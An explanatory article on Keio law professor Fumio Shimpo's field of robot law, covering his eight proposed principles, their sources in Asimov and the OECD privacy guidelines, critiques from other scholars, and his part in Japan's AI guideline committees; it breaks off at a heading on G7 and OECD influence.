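# Fumio Shimpo's principles of robot law and Japanese AI governance

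## Fumio Shimpo and the start of robot law in Japan

Fumio Shimpo (新保 史生) is a professor in the Faculty of Policy Management at Keio University in Japan, and one of several scholars there who set out in the mid-2010s to establish a field of study on the legal problems of robots. Shimpo calls the field robot law, and it covers the legal questions that robots, artificial intelligence (AI) and networked devices raise across all branches of law. Shimpo proposed eight principles for the field in October 2015 and has since sat on government committees that draft Japan's AI guidelines.

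Fumio Shimpo worked on privacy law before turning to robots. According to Keio University's staff profile, *新保 史生*, Shimpo took a first degree in economics and then, in March 1999, a doctorate in law from Komazawa University with a thesis on the right to privacy in constitutional law. Shimpo worked in the privacy office of a Japanese information-processing association in 2001 and 2002, and later became vice-chair of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) working party on security and privacy in the digital economy. Shimpo won a Japanese communications award in 2018 for that and similar work.

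The OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines contain eight principles. Among other things, an organisation should limit the personal data it collects, state what the data are for, keep them secure and let people see what it holds on them. The guidelines do not bind states, but they shaped data protection laws around the world. Japan passed its first such law for government bodies in 1988. Companies worked from guidelines until 2003, when Japan passed the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI), its first data protection law covering private business.

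A non-binding principle is a published standard of conduct whose breach carries no legal penalty. In Japan, the line between such standards and law is blurred. Shimpo points out, in the summary of a 2023 book on Japanese privacy law, that officials use guidelines issued alongside a statute to interpret it and to decide how to enforce it. A company that treats these guidelines as optional may therefore break the statute.

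The other common model for robot rules comes from fiction. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws, from the 1950 book *I, Robot*, require a robot not to harm a human being or allow one to come to harm, to obey humans unless that would break the first law, and to protect itself unless that would break either of the others. They are an idea with no legal force, as Shimpo argued in *ロボットと人工知能の普及と法的課題* (2017), the printed version of a November 2016 talk on robots, AI and the law. Shimpo wanted rules that could have legal force.

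### The society that did not form

Shimpo gave a short chronology of the field's beginnings in slides on AI and consumer protection, *AI、ロボット、IoT及びビッグデータの活用における消費者保護をめぐる諸課題について* (Shimpo, 2018). The chronology starts with a session on robots and social institutions at a Keio research forum in November 2014. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence set up an ethics committee the next month. In February 2015, a study group on AI and society began work, following Koichi Takahashi's plan to bring together philosophy, economics, law, politics and sociology.

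At a preparatory meeting for a Robot Law Society on 11 October 2015, Shimpo gave a paper titled "Why 'robot law'?" and presented the eight principles.

In July 2018, almost three years later, Shimpo wrote that the effort had not got as far as founding the society, and no later record of a founding is known. It is unclear why the effort stalled. Shimpo's slides begin with misunderstandings about the field. The first point is that nobody is aiming to enact a statute called "Robot Law", and next to it Shimpo mentions the need to answer the worries of industry and developers. Those worries may well have slowed the effort, though Shimpo does not give them as the reason the society was not founded.

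The Information Network Law Association, an academic body, started its Robot Law Study Group on 21 May 2016, with Shimpo as its head. By 2018 the group had held regular meetings on developments abroad, consumer protection and criminal law. The Robotics Society of Japan also had a committee on law and ethics, where Shimpo was an officer under the Kyoto law professor Tatsuhiko Inatani (Inatani and Asada, 2021, *ロボットの法及び倫理に関する研究専門委員会 2020年度報告書*). The committee's other members included philosophers, engineers and a novelist.

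Shimpo was not the first Japanese lawyer to write about robot law. Takato Natsui, a law professor at Meiji University, suggested in a 1997 book on network society that Asimov's laws might become the most important principles for the society of the future. Susumu Hirano of Chuo University, a New York attorney who had worked in the legal departments of a car maker and a mobile phone company, wrote a textbook called *Robot Law*, which had reached an enlarged second edition by 2024, as Hirano notes in *AI法案とAI制度研究会* (2025). According to Hosei University's notice of the book, *ロボット法*, it is built around two properties of robots: people cannot fully control them and cannot see how they reach their decisions. Work on robot law had also begun abroad, where American scholars were presenting papers at the We Robot conference in Miami by 2012.

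### Why a separate field?

Shimpo's argument begins with the idea that information security failures can cause physical injuries once computers can move. Shimpo told the 2016 audience that most people regard a virus on their PC as somebody else's problem, but malware in a household robot or a self-driving car can cause an accident. Shimpo called this a shift from virtual problems to real ones, and it explains why a privacy and security lawyer would see robots as the next subject.

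Product liability lets an injured person claim from a manufacturer without proving carelessness, and Shimpo accepts that it covers a defective robot with AI inside. It does not cover information as such. If a standalone program causes damage, the victim has to rely on ordinary tort law, which requires negligence, and negligence requires that somebody could have foreseen the harm. In *法・経済・経営とAI・ロボット技術の対話による将来の社会制度の共創*, the first-year report of a research project, Shimpo considers the case where an AI system reaches a harmful decision by itself, outside the range of human control. It is then hard to hold the developer or maker to account, and Shimpo thought existing law probably could not settle who should be. The gap in liability is therefore limited, and is widest for software that is not part of a physical product and for decisions nobody could have predicted.

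Shimpo said the biggest problem was that nobody had systematically worked out what there was to discuss. People kept returning to accidents and blame, as if that were the whole subject. The project responded by sorting problems into those that had already arisen, those about to arise, those certain to arise but with no case yet, and those still unknown.

Shimpo's concerns were also commercial. Shimpo observed that Japan led the world in industrial robots and made many of the components in drones and robot vacuum cleaners, but that foreign companies sold the finished products. Whoever writes the rules for a technology gains an advantage, and Shimpo thought Japanese companies were much keener to comply with rules than to help make them. Shimpo also thought developers were holding back even where no regulation existed, which is an argument for clarifying the law rather than leaving it alone.

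Natsui disagreed with much of the enterprise. In *アシモフの原則の終焉* ("The End of Asimov's Principles"), Natsui (2017) argues that norms can govern only what can be controlled. A programmer can control how an autonomous robot starts but cannot know in advance everything it will decide. Natsui concludes that a law that tries to govern such robots by norms can never work, and that a law limited to controllable machines should be called industrial robotics law. Natsui treats damage caused by robots as a matter of ordinary tort and contract law, and would reserve the term "robot law" in the strict sense for problems that fit no existing branch of law.

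The first half of this does not really apply to Shimpo, whose robot law is mostly addressed to the people who make, sell and use the machines. The second half does, because if tort, contract or criminal law already covers every problem, "robot law" is only a collection of material from other fields. But Natsui's own premise weakens this argument on liability. If the programmer cannot know what the robot will decide, the foreseeability that negligence depends on will be missing.

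### A map by branch of law

Shimpo's fullest attempt to list the questions is *ロボット法をめぐる法領域別課題の鳥瞰* ("A bird's-eye view of robot law problems by legal field") (Shimpo, 2017), a paper in the first volume of a Japanese journal of information law. A series of two-page columns organized the same way came out alongside it. The 2018 slides condense the list to one page, under constitutional, administrative, civil and criminal law.

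Shimpo treats privacy, equality, free expression, due process, work and the military use of robots as issues of constitutional law. A robot that moves around a home or a street raises a privacy problem because it needs cameras, microphones and sensors, which constantly record everyone nearby, including people who never agreed to deal with it.

Administrative law covers drones, radio control and automated cars on public roads. Advocates said that automated cars would ease congestion, but Shimpo doubted that they would once they had to obey speed limits while sharing the road with human drivers. He gave the example of Tokyo's Metropolitan Expressway, where the limit is generally 60 kilometres an hour, and 40 on one central stretch.

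The civil law issues Shimpo mapped range from liability and consumer protection to contracts, copyright and medical care. He sketched a hypothetical "AI Consumer Contract Act" for cases in which a shopper is persuaded to buy something by a seller that is in fact an AI system using a detailed profile of the shopper's tastes. The business would have to get the customer to confirm, before ordering, that they knew they were dealing with AI. If it did not, an order that the AI had talked the customer into would be void.

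The clearest example, from criminal law, is a gap in Japan's statute on unauthorised computer access. It punishes someone who breaks into a robot over a network, but not someone who rewrites the robot's program directly on the machine. Shimpo also asks how far the developer of an AI system would be responsible for crimes committed with it, and cites the Winny case, in which the creator of a file-sharing program was acquitted of aiding copyright infringement for lack of intent.

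The examples support a modest version of Shimpo's case. Each clearly belongs to an existing branch of law, as Natsui would expect, but the map helps a consumer lawyer and a criminal lawyer see that they are dealing with the same machine.

### Should an AI system be a legal person?

One item on the map would not fit neatly into any branch, because it concerns who can hold rights. In the 2016 talk, Shimpo addressed the fear that AI would replace workers. Shimpo suggested that the law might one day recognise an "AI person", much as it already recognises companies as persons, instead of giving the usual advice to look for jobs that only humans can do. Rights would bring duties, and Shimpo named working, paying tax and providing education. If a company replaced staff with AI, the AI could pay the tax.

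The following year Shimpo broke the idea into its legal parts. The outline of a talk to a government-hosted study group, *ＡＩ・ロボット技術の進化に向けた社会・法制度の共創* (Shimpo, 2017), has separate headings for the capacity to hold rights, the capacity to form an intention, the capacity to perform legal acts, and contracts that AI makes. A person can have one of these capacities without another. A small child, for example, can own property but cannot make most contracts alone. Shimpo wondered whether the law should treat an "immature" AI system in the same way, requiring a guardian's consent for its contracts, and what should happen if the system had passed itself off as an adult human.

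By July 2018 Shimpo had turned the suggestion into a set of questions. He discussed a European Parliament report that floated "electronic person" status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, so that they could be responsible for making good the damage they cause, and asked whether Japan would need to consider something similar. The July 2018 discussion also mentions taxing AI persons as a possible way to fund a basic income. Shimpo noted that under present law a robot is movable property, so it can be the object of a contract but not a party to one. *The Principal Japanese AI and Robot Law* (Shimpo, 2018), an English paper from the same year, describes AI and robots as "nothing more than tools" for the time being.

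It is unclear whether Shimpo still favours the idea, as no later statement for or against it is known. The tax argument was probably the weakest one for it, since a government could tax companies that replace staff with software without making the software a person. Liability is a better reason, but only if the electronic person has its own money to pay with. Natsui rejects the premise, arguing that a robot bears no legal responsibility and that the law should hold its owner, manager or maker responsible instead.

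### From autonomous robots to avatars

From November 2016 to March 2020, Shimpo led a publicly funded project on AI and social institutions for the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), with groups for law, economics and management. In JST's final assessment, *「人と情報のエコシステム」研究開発領域 研究開発プロジェクト事後評価報告書*, the evaluators judged the results sufficient and credited the project with contributions to an OECD recommendation, a revised Japanese standard on personal data and arrangements for data transfers between Japan and the EU. They were less satisfied with how the groups worked together, and found that two promising topics, basic income and the auditing of AI, no longer seemed prominent. The work on basic income might have properly tested the idea of taxing AI persons.

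A second grant, from June 2019 to March 2024, covered the law and social norms of conversational robots. Its entry in KAKEN, the database of Japanese research grants, is titled *Research and Development of Communicative Intelligence Systems and Legal / Social Norms* and lists the legal scholar Koichi Nagashima as a co-investigator. He used the legal treatment of animals as a model for robots. Nagashima (2021), in *ロボットの保護・利用に関する法・倫理・政策*, observes that the law sorts animals into categories and treats each according to its status, which helps the public accept animals as part of society. Robots might be treated similarly, with different rules for development, for trials that collect data and for everyday use, which could give a robot its own legal status without making it a person.

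Shimpo also presented a paper on autonomous weapons at a meeting that Natsui hosted in March 2019. Otani (2019), who was in the audience, reports in *第4回法と情報研究会研究報告会 聴講報告* that the paper distinguished weapons that act with no human in the loop from automated defences in which a human still decides, and that it discussed states' duty to review new weapons under the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

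Since 2020 Shimpo has worked mainly on cybernetic avatars, which are robots or on-screen figures that a person operates from a distance. Shimpo first joined a project led by the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro and, since October 2022, has led one on making avatars safe and trustworthy to use. An avatar usually has a person behind it, so the legal difficulty is identifying that person, whereas with autonomous robots it was that there might be no human decision to which the law could attach responsibility. In a 2024 article Shimpo proposed checking the operator's identity, checking the avatar's identity separately, and then certifying the link between the two. Shimpo has also expanded the name of the field to "AI, Robot, and Avatar Law".

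## The eight principles of robot law: wording, sources and objections

The list that Shimpo presented in October 2015 has the English title "New Eight Principles of Laws of Robotics (Tentative Proposal)". In the printed version of the November 2016 talk, Shimpo gives eight names in this order, with no explanation of any of them:

1. humans first (人間第一)
2. obedience to orders (命令服従)
3. secrecy (秘密保持)
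4. use limitation (利用制限)
5. safety (安全保護)
6. openness and transparency (公開・透明性)
7. individual participation (個人参加)
8. responsibility (責任)

For details, Shimpo refers readers to the 2017 survey of robot law by legal field, an English handbook chapter from 2018 and *Robot Rules* (2019), Jacob Turner's book on regulating AI. Readers can tell from the names alone where most of the principles come from, but not who has to do what.

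### Asimov and the OECD

| Shimpo's principle | Nearest of Asimov's Three Laws | Nearest OECD privacy principle |
|---|---|---|
| Humans first | First law: do not harm humans | None |
| Obedience to orders | Second law: obey humans | None |
| Secrecy | None | None by name |
| Use limitation | None | Use limitation |
| Safety | None by name | Security safeguards |
| Openness and transparency | None | Openness |
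| Individual participation | None | Individual participation |
| Responsibility | None | Accountability |

Four of the last five principles have exactly the usual Japanese names of the OECD principles, and the other adds "transparency" to the OECD's "openness". This makes "safety" (安全保護) ambiguous, because the term means protecting data against loss or theft in the OECD list, but most readers of a list about robots would take it to mean protecting people from the machine.

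Shimpo's list has no counterpart to Asimov's third law, self-preservation, or to three OECD principles: collecting data fairly and within limits, keeping them accurate, and stating the purpose when collecting them. The missing purpose rule matters most because the OECD's use limitation principle bars an organisation from using data beyond its stated purposes, unless the person consents or the law allows it. If nobody has to state a purpose, it is hard to say when a use goes too far. Shimpo may, however, have meant "use limitation" as a limit on what people use the robot itself for, which the name also allows.

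In a 2020 article, *ＡＩ原則は機能するか？* ("Do AI principles work?"), Shimpo wrote that the OECD principles were the model for the list and that the first hint came from RoboLaw, an EU-funded project on robots, law and ethics that published guidelines in September 2014. Shimpo calls RoboLaw the first systematic attempt to examine the legal problems of robots, and notes that its budget was 1.49 million euros, while Japanese reports of this kind now rarely cost more than 100 million yen. The RoboLaw team still did not arrive at a systematic set of guidelines and had to start from particular problems, whereas Shimpo began with general principles.

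Shimpo did not consider Asimov's laws to be law, so he offered the eight principles as a shared starting point for thinking about how people should use robots.

Shimpo provisionally called this approach "Robot Law by Design". Shimpo told the 2016 audience that people should design the principles of robot law in advance instead of thinking of them afterwards. The phrase recalls "privacy by design", which means building privacy protection into a product from the start, for example by making a camera blur faces before it stores an image. Shimpo, however, was talking about designing the law early, and the description does not require a robot to carry legal rules in its software.

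### A care robot and a bedroom camera

The following illustration does not come from Shimpo. A son buys a care robot for his mother, who lives alone and makes her own decisions. The robot uses a camera to navigate and detect falls. The son orders it to send him footage from her bedroom. She has not agreed to this.

The principle of obedience to orders supports sending the footage if the son is someone whose orders count, but its name does not specify whose orders do. If the mother has told the robot to keep its camera off in the bedroom, it will have to disobey one of them. The principle of secrecy supports refusing if it protects her private life from her family as well as from strangers.

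"Humans first" is not much help, because both of them are human. The principle would matter if she had fallen and could not reach a phone, since an alert or even a picture might then save her life. Otherwise, much depends on whether the intrusion counts as harm. In the 2016 talk, Shimpo separated uses of AI that endanger people, for example through crime or rights violations, from uses that are only unpleasant, such as analysing someone's behaviour to get them to buy something. Shimpo wanted measures against the dangerous uses as soon as possible. Regular secret filming in a bedroom is probably one of the dangerous uses. A son who looks in once because his mother has not answered the phone is a harder case.

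Use limitation gives the clearest reason to refuse. The camera is there for navigation and detecting falls, so sending pictures to a relative is a new use. But this argument works only if somebody has stated the camera's purpose. The OECD has a rule requiring this, which Shimpo's list lacks.

Safety, if it means data security, would require the robot to check that the order really came from the son and to protect the footage while sending it. Physical safety might support checking on the mother now and then. Openness and transparency would require someone to tell her that the robot can send video and who can ask for it, but telling her would not settle whether the robot may send it. Responsibility means that the son, the maker or the care company must answer for what happens.

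The principle of individual participation takes the mother's own view into account. In the OECD guidelines, it lets people find out what data an organisation holds about them and challenge it. She could ask to see the footage and have it erased, but only after the robot had recorded it. A stronger version for robots would let her decide at the time whether to allow the recording, and she might agree to it.

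So obedience means sending the son the footage, secrecy means withholding it, and individual participation means asking the mother. Shimpo numbers the principles but states no order of priority in the list, whereas each of Asimov's laws gives way to those above it. If Shimpo's numbers were a ranking, obedience would take priority over secrecy and the son would get his footage, which Shimpo, a privacy lawyer, surely did not intend.

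The OECD principles are not ranked, which mostly works because they all bind the same party, the organisation that holds the data. Adding a duty to obey brings in other people's wishes, so the list also needs a rule about who may give a robot which orders.

### Would principles discourage developers?

The earliest objection came from industry. Shimpo recalls that when he published the principles, opponents feared that tighter regulation would discourage technical development. He cites a January 2016 headline in the industrial newspaper *Nikkan Kogyo Shimbun*, worded as a question about whether the founding of the robot law society had run into difficulty, which mentioned dissent from people in the industry. Their opposition may have slowed the effort, but a headline worded as a question is weak evidence that it did.

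The fear was reasonable, because a manufacturer cannot tell from a name like "humans first" what it would have to build, and an official could later interpret the name broadly.

Shimpo denied that anyone wanted a "Robot Law" statute, and replied in the 2018 slides that the field did not aim to argue from a premise of absolute safety. He also distinguished regulation that gets in the way from regulation needed to fill a gap in the law. In 2020, he added the commercial argument that principles give developers a good opportunity to show that they take safety seriously, and that if enough do so, others will follow.

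This is a good answer for the 2015 list, which bound nobody. It is less convincing for what came next, because by 2020 Shimpo was proposing to put basic principles into a statute, although one meant to promote new technology. Companies had expected principles to lead to law, and his proposal moved in that direction. Shimpo gives no evidence on how much such principles would deter development or increase trust.

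### Should the duties fall on robots or on people?

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public body that funds research, had already brought together experts to write a reply to Asimov. They drafted five principles in 2010 and put them online in 2011. Robohub's *A round up of robotics and AI ethics* (2018) reproduces the wording. Under the principles, nobody should design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm humans, except for national security. Humans are the responsible agents, and should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including on privacy, as far as practicable. Robots are products and should be safe and secure. A robot's design should not deceive vulnerable users about whether it is a machine. Finally, each robot should have a person legally responsible for it.

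Joanna Bryson (2016), one of the drafters, explains in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that the first three principles correct Asimov's laws. A robot is not a responsible party, so the rule against killing has to apply to the people who make and use it. Even obeying implies that the robot is a moral agent. A robot has no self to protect, so the third principle protects humans by requiring a sound product. The drafters worried that companies and governments could otherwise hold a robot responsible for what they had done with it.

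Bryson compares the last principle to a number plate. If you find an empty car smashed into your house, you can trace its owner from the plate, and you should be able to do the same with a robot.

Shimpo's second principle is open to this objection because its name implies that the robot is the one that obeys. "Responsibility" is also weaker than the British version because it does not identify who is responsible. The 2020 article does not address the point. Shimpo briefly mentions the EPSRC principles but describes them too narrowly, as concerning industrial robots. Bryson links their emphasis on privacy to robots that share a home with a family and have access to its conversations, documents and routines.

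One reply is that the principles can bind people and organisations instead of robots. The OECD principles already bind organisations, so the five that Shimpo took from them can easily do the same. The principle of obedience can become a duty on designers to make robots that an authorised person can direct and stop. Natsui quotes a 2016 draft report for the European Parliament that takes this approach to Asimov's laws. It states that they must apply to designers, producers and operators, because nobody can convert the laws into machine code.

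This reply to Shimpo needs qualifying, because he suggested an "AI person" in the same 2016 talk. A robot with legal rights and duties could itself have a duty to obey. But as long as the law treats robots as property, the EPSRC wording is better, because an injured person can tell from it whom to look for.

The British principles are also relevant to industry's complaint because they show, as Shimpo said, that principles can serve an industry's interests. According to Bryson, the research council feared that the public might reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and the drafters wanted to give people confidence in the technology.

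### Norms for what nobody can control

Natsui criticized robot law in general, arguing that norms are pointless for things nobody can control. Natsui lists a 2016 article by Shimpo among the literature but does not discuss the eight principles, though part of the argument applies to them. Natsui says that Asimov's second law could never have worked as a rule of engineering, because a programmer cannot know in advance every order people will give. The same is true of Shimpo's "obedience to orders" if it means programming a robot to carry out whatever anyone tells it.

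Natsui also rejects one kind of safety by design, arguing that an automatic stop built into a fully autonomous system will always fail because a system that keeps learning may one day far exceed the humans who try to command it. Robot Law by Design, as Shimpo described it, concerns when people write the law, so this objection does not apply to it. The objection is also a prediction about machines much more capable than their makers, so it is not a reason to build a delivery robot without a stop button.

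Natsui's proposals are compatible with most of the eight principles. He accepts that legal norms work on the human who manages an AI system. He would also require the maker of a fully autonomous system to set the range within which it may operate, and to supply it only for use within that range. An owner who uses a robot vacuum cleaner at home risks little more than his own belongings, but if he lets it onto a public road and it causes an accident, he should bear the full liability. These rules apply the principles of use limitation and responsibility to people. The objection is strong against a law addressed to the machine itself, but much weaker against one that limits where people may let it operate.

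Natsui even allows for a robot law in the narrow sense, covering machines that go beyond the standard definition of an industrial robot but are not yet fully autonomous, provided that the people who work on it understand the technical standards. For example, if a legislator wants every robot to run a program that stops it from harming people, Natsui says somebody must first check whether ordinary industrial robots have enough processing power and memory to run it. If they do not, the standards have to change before the law does.

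### From names to tests

Shimpo has since taken up technical standards, which, unlike bare principles, give engineers something to test a machine against. Keio University's *Papers* lists a June 2025 article by Shimpo whose title means "The intersection of the laws that apply to robots with ISO standards and JIS". ISO standards are international, and JIS are Japan's national standards.

Existing robot standards deal mainly with physical danger. Under ISO 12100, which covers machinery in general, designers identify hazards, assess the risks and reduce them through the design itself, protective devices and information for users. Industrial and service robots have separate safety standards.

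The Japan AI Safety Institute is a government-backed body set up in 2024 to work on ways of evaluating AI safety. In July 2026 it published *AI ロボティクスに関するセーフティ評価観点ガイド*, a guide to evaluating the safety of AI robots that share space with people. The guide covers psychological and social risks as well as physical ones. The group behind it included Kawasaki Heavy Industries, Hitachi, Panasonic and Fujitsu, although Shimpo had once complained that large Japanese companies were reluctant to help write the rules.

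The institute sets out nine things to evaluate: physical safety, sensible operation, stability, human intervention, privacy, explainability, verifiability, sound perception and judgement, and appropriate interaction. It does not cite Shimpo's principles, and any resemblance may come from a shared concern with the same problems. But several of its example checks show what such principles could mean in practice:

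- For human intervention, the operator decides who may take control of the robot, makes them prove their identity, and keeps a record of who did what and when.
- For privacy, the operator collects as little information as possible, prevents its use for other purposes, and tells people about cameras, microphones and cloud storage.
- For explainability, a robot that cannot carry out a request, for example because the user lacks permission, gives a reason the user can understand instead of just refusing or falling silent.
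- For verifiability, the robot's logs include the AI's output, the final control commands and any human intervention, so that investigators can reconstruct an accident.

The privacy checks include limits on collection and purpose, which are missing from Shimpo's list. They also show a conflict that isn't apparent from the names of the eight principles. Investigators need detailed logs to find out who was responsible for an accident, but the institute warns that keeping too much information can violate privacy.

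The guide is not binding, and the institute says it does not guarantee safety or compliance with the law. Companies must work out the pass marks for their own robots. The guide is based on two cases, a robot that serves customers in places such as restaurants and a remotely supervised delivery robot, so a company would have to adapt the guide for home care.

The checks would help the mother if her son had no permission to use the care robot's camera. The robot would refuse him and explain why, and it could log the attempt. The checks would help her much less if he had set up the robot and given himself permission. She should know about the camera, and a ban on using footage for other purposes might protect her, depending on what purposes the son and the company had chosen. But none of the example privacy checks gives the person on camera a right to see the footage, delete it or overrule whoever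 controls the robot.

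## What the official record shows of Shimpo's part in Japan's AI guidelines

Shimpo described Japanese policy for readers abroad in a 2018 handbook chapter, "The Principal Japanese AI and Robot Strategy and Research toward Establishing Basic Principles". In an open-access paper with nearly the same title, Shimpo argues that if autonomous robots are used throughout society, lawyers will have to re-examine the law thoroughly.

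The main policy of the period was the New Robot Strategy of February 2015. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's *Summary of Japan's Robot Strategy* (2015), robots were becoming autonomous, gathering information and joining networks, so that even cars, phones and houses would become robots. The government wanted Japan to be the world's centre of robot innovation and the world's leading user of robots, including in small firms, nursing care and infrastructure.

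In the November 2016 talk, Shimpo described how the ministries had divided the work. For automated driving, the economy ministry dealt with the car itself and the transport ministry with safety standards and inspections. On AI, the communications ministry, the education ministry and the Cabinet Office had each just started work of its own. There was no systematic list of the legal questions, and Shimpo tried to provide one with his map by branch of law.

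### What Shimpo told the Cabinet Office

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which oversees telecommunications, had the earliest of these AI groups. Its study group on AI networking first met on 2 February 2016 under Osamu Sudoh of the University of Tokyo and, according to the ministry's overview, looked ahead to the 2040s. The group's interim report of April 2016 contained eight draft principles for developing AI. Shimpo's speaker profile from November 2016 lists him as a member of the group and as holding a research post at the ministry's policy institute, which ran the group.

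The minutes of the Cabinet Office's advisory board on AI and human society are more useful for tracing what Shimpo did, because they record who said what. At the second meeting, in July 2016, Shimpo warned that looking only at individual cases could lead to unnecessary regulation and discourage research. A few months earlier, industry had made much the same complaint about Shimpo's eight principles.

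Shimpo also told the board not to copy the New Robot Strategy's timetable, which assigned particular problems to particular ministries' regulators. He thought that would produce narrow work and unnecessary rules. He wanted the ministries to work in parallel while the Cabinet Office gathered their views. The mathematician Noriko Arai disagreed about the cases. She said that if the board stayed general, each ministry's committee would still look at its own small area and frighten developers. She added that companies would also be afraid to develop anything if the government discussed nothing. The chair, Yuko Harayama, answered Shimpo that the board would publish basic ideas for the ministries to bear in mind and would not give them orders.

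The same minutes show that the secretariat had proposed five fields for case studies: transport, manufacturing, finance, personal services and communication. Shimpo pointed out that health care was missing and said that finance, medicine and telecommunications were urgent, since organisations in those fields handle sensitive information. Harayama promised to consider his request. By the last meeting, in January 2017, the draft report had dropped finance, leaving four fields. It did not treat health care as a field of its own, although it may have covered it under personal services.

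Shimpo said that the law could not determine whose life an automated car should sacrifice in an unavoidable crash. He said the board should first ask who gets to make that rule, since the state, the manufacturer and the user were all candidates.

The clearest evidence that Shimpo influenced the wording of an official text comes from the minutes of the January 2017 meeting. When the secretariat presented the draft report, it credited Arai and Shimpo with the point that anyone deciding whether to use AI should also weigh the risk of not using it. This is one idea in a report of about 21,000 characters.

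Shimpo asked for further changes at that meeting:

- The section on law opened with liability for accidents, which suggested that AI would cause them. He wanted it to open with the use of AI and bring in accidents as an example.
- The draft discussed rights to access data, to move them between services and to be forgotten. He pointed out that neither the APPI nor its coming revision provided for these, and wanted the report to treat them as matters for international discussion.
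- He wanted the report to cover profiling, meaning the use of AI to infer things about a person from data, and to mention privacy as well as the protection of personal data. Police were already starting to use profiling to predict crime, he said.
- The draft could be read as saying that the Robot Law Study Group belonged to the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. Shimpo, who headed the group, asked for a correction.

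Harayama thanked him without saying which of these suggestions she would accept. They are good evidence of what Shimpo cared about at the time, but much weaker evidence of what the government adopted. Shimpo asked the board to present its report as the start of a discussion.

### The Conference toward AI Network Society

In October 2016 the communications ministry reorganised its study group as the Conference toward AI Network Society. Under its draft founding terms, the Conference was to add explanations to the development principles and turn them into draft guidelines for international discussion.

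A membership list from about 2017 shows Shimpo on the Conference and on its subcommittee for development principles, but not on the subcommittee that assessed AI's effects. The development subcommittee was responsible for the eight principles, and he was one of 38 people on it, counting the chair and a technical adviser. The others included law professors, practising lawyers, AI researchers and executives from NEC, Fujitsu, Hitachi, IBM, Microsoft and Google. Susumu Hirano, who wrote the *Robot Law* textbook, was the chair.

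Shimpo has stayed on the main Conference for a decade. The ministry's lists for March 2025, November 2025 and 7 August 2026 all include him. He is not on the November 2025 or August 2026 lists for the Conference's AI governance group, which Hirano also chairs.

These records do not show that Shimpo was a central figure in Japan's AI policy as a whole. He was not among those present when the Cabinet Office's council on human-centred AI principles met in February 2019, or when the government's AI strategy panel met in November 2025. These absences do not prove that he wasn't a member of either body, since he also missed an October 2016 meeting of the advisory board he did belong to.

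The Conference has produced guidelines for different groups. Its draft AI development guidelines of 2017 were for people who build AI systems. They consisted of principles with explanations and were not binding, because they were a draft for other countries to discuss.

At a joint meeting in June 2023, Soichiro Kozuka, a law professor on the Conference, recalled that after much debate the members had decided that the 2019 AI utilisation guidelines would cover businesses that use AI but not ordinary end users. He thought ChatGPT had made this choice out of date, because schools were now asking how their pupils should use it, according to the ministry's summary of the meeting, *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議（第 24 回） ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第 20 回） 合同会議 議事概要* (2023).

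At that meeting the officials proposed merging the existing guidelines into one. The economy ministry had its own set, which the lawyer Takafumi Ochiai described as guidance on how companies could check themselves, while the Conference's texts covered the risks more broadly. An official named Takamura called the work a rush job. He hoped to have the first version by the end of 2023 and expected people to say it was not good enough.

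The AI Guidelines for Business came out in April 2024, and the ministries updated them to version 1.1 in March 2025. In slides from the economy ministry, the official Shiho Nagano describes the guidelines as a living document that the ministries keep revising. They are voluntary and give separate advice to developers, providers and business users. A developer sets out how its AI can be used safely. A provider builds a service within those limits and tells customers what to watch for, and a business user follows the provider's instructions. This is close to Natsui's demand that makers define the range within which a system may operate, but Natsui wanted this to be an obligation.

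Ten guidelines apply to all three groups. Most cover familiar subjects such as safety, privacy, transparency and accountability, but the list also includes education, fair competition and innovation. A company should do more when a risk is more likely or more serious. It analyses its risks, sets goals, builds a management system to meet them, checks the results and starts again when the technology or the law changes.

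The published minutes do not show how much of this is Shimpo's work. The June 2023 summary records that he attended but includes no remarks by him. He may still have spoken, since the summary covers only the main exchanges. The officials also kept the outline of the new guidelines from the public and planned to carry out the revision over a mailing list for members, where Shimpo may have contributed a good deal or nothing at all.

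### Two lists of eight

The case for Shimpo's influence looks stronger when we compare the ministry's eight draft principles with his own. Shimpo presented his in October 2015, and the study group he sat on published its draft six months later. The wording below comes from *AI-NW研究開発８原則 と ロボット工学３原則* (Hirano, 2016), a set of slides shown at the subcommittee's first meeting.

| Ministry's draft principle | What it asks for | Nearest of Shimpo's principles |
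|---|---|---|
| Transparency | People can verify and explain what the system does | Openness and transparency |
| User assistance | The system supports users and gives them suitable choices | None |
| Controllability | Humans can control the system | Obedience to orders |
| Security | The system is robust and reliable | Safety, if this means data security |
| Safety | The system does not endanger the life or body of users or others | Safety |
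| Privacy | The system does not violate the privacy of users or others | Secrecy |
| Ethics | Developers respect human dignity and individual autonomy | Humans first |
| Accountability | Developers answer to users and others affected | Responsibility |

Only one principle, safety (安全保護), has the same Japanese name in both lists, and it is fifth in each. But the ministry uses the term for bodily safety and has a separate principle for security. Shimpo took it from the OECD, where it means protecting data, so the shared name may be a coincidence.

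Controllability is also less like obedience than it seems. A care robot that its owner can always switch off is controllable, even if it refuses an order to film somebody's bedroom. The ministry's version avoids the problem of whose orders count, unless two people disagree about whether to switch the robot off. Its accountability principle is also more specific than Shimpo's because it places accountability on developers.

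The ministry's draft has no counterpart to two of Shimpo's principles, use limitation and individual participation. Both come from data protection law, and they are the ones I would expect the study group to keep if it had started from a privacy lawyer's list. Their absence is some evidence that it did not, though the group could have dropped them because its draft was about building AI systems rather than holding data.

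Hirano compared the ministry's principles with Asimov's laws and did not mention Shimpo's. He tested both on a case in which a school bus swerves in front of a self-driving car carrying one passenger. The car can go straight on and kill 30 to 40 children and their driver, or turn and kill its passenger. The safety principle protects both users and third parties, so it does not determine what the car should do, and neither does Asimov's first law. Hirano also warned that the safety and privacy principles could conflict with each other, a weakness that Shimpo's list shares.

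Hirano's argument for transparency came from product liability. In an American case about a 2005 Toyota Camry that accelerated suddenly, the question was whether the driver had pressed the wrong pedal or the car had malfunctioned. Toyota's software did not record its own failures. The court refused to let the missing record protect the company, because a manufacturer could then escape liability whenever a defect destroyed the evidence of itself. Shimpo's argument for transparency began instead with the OECD's openness principle.

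The overlap is real but is weak evidence of authorship, because anyone writing principles for AI in 2016 would probably have included safety, privacy and some form of responsibility. Shimpo had the opportunity to influence the draft and may well have done so, but no known record attributes any of the eight principles to him.

### Did Japan influence the G7 and the OECD?

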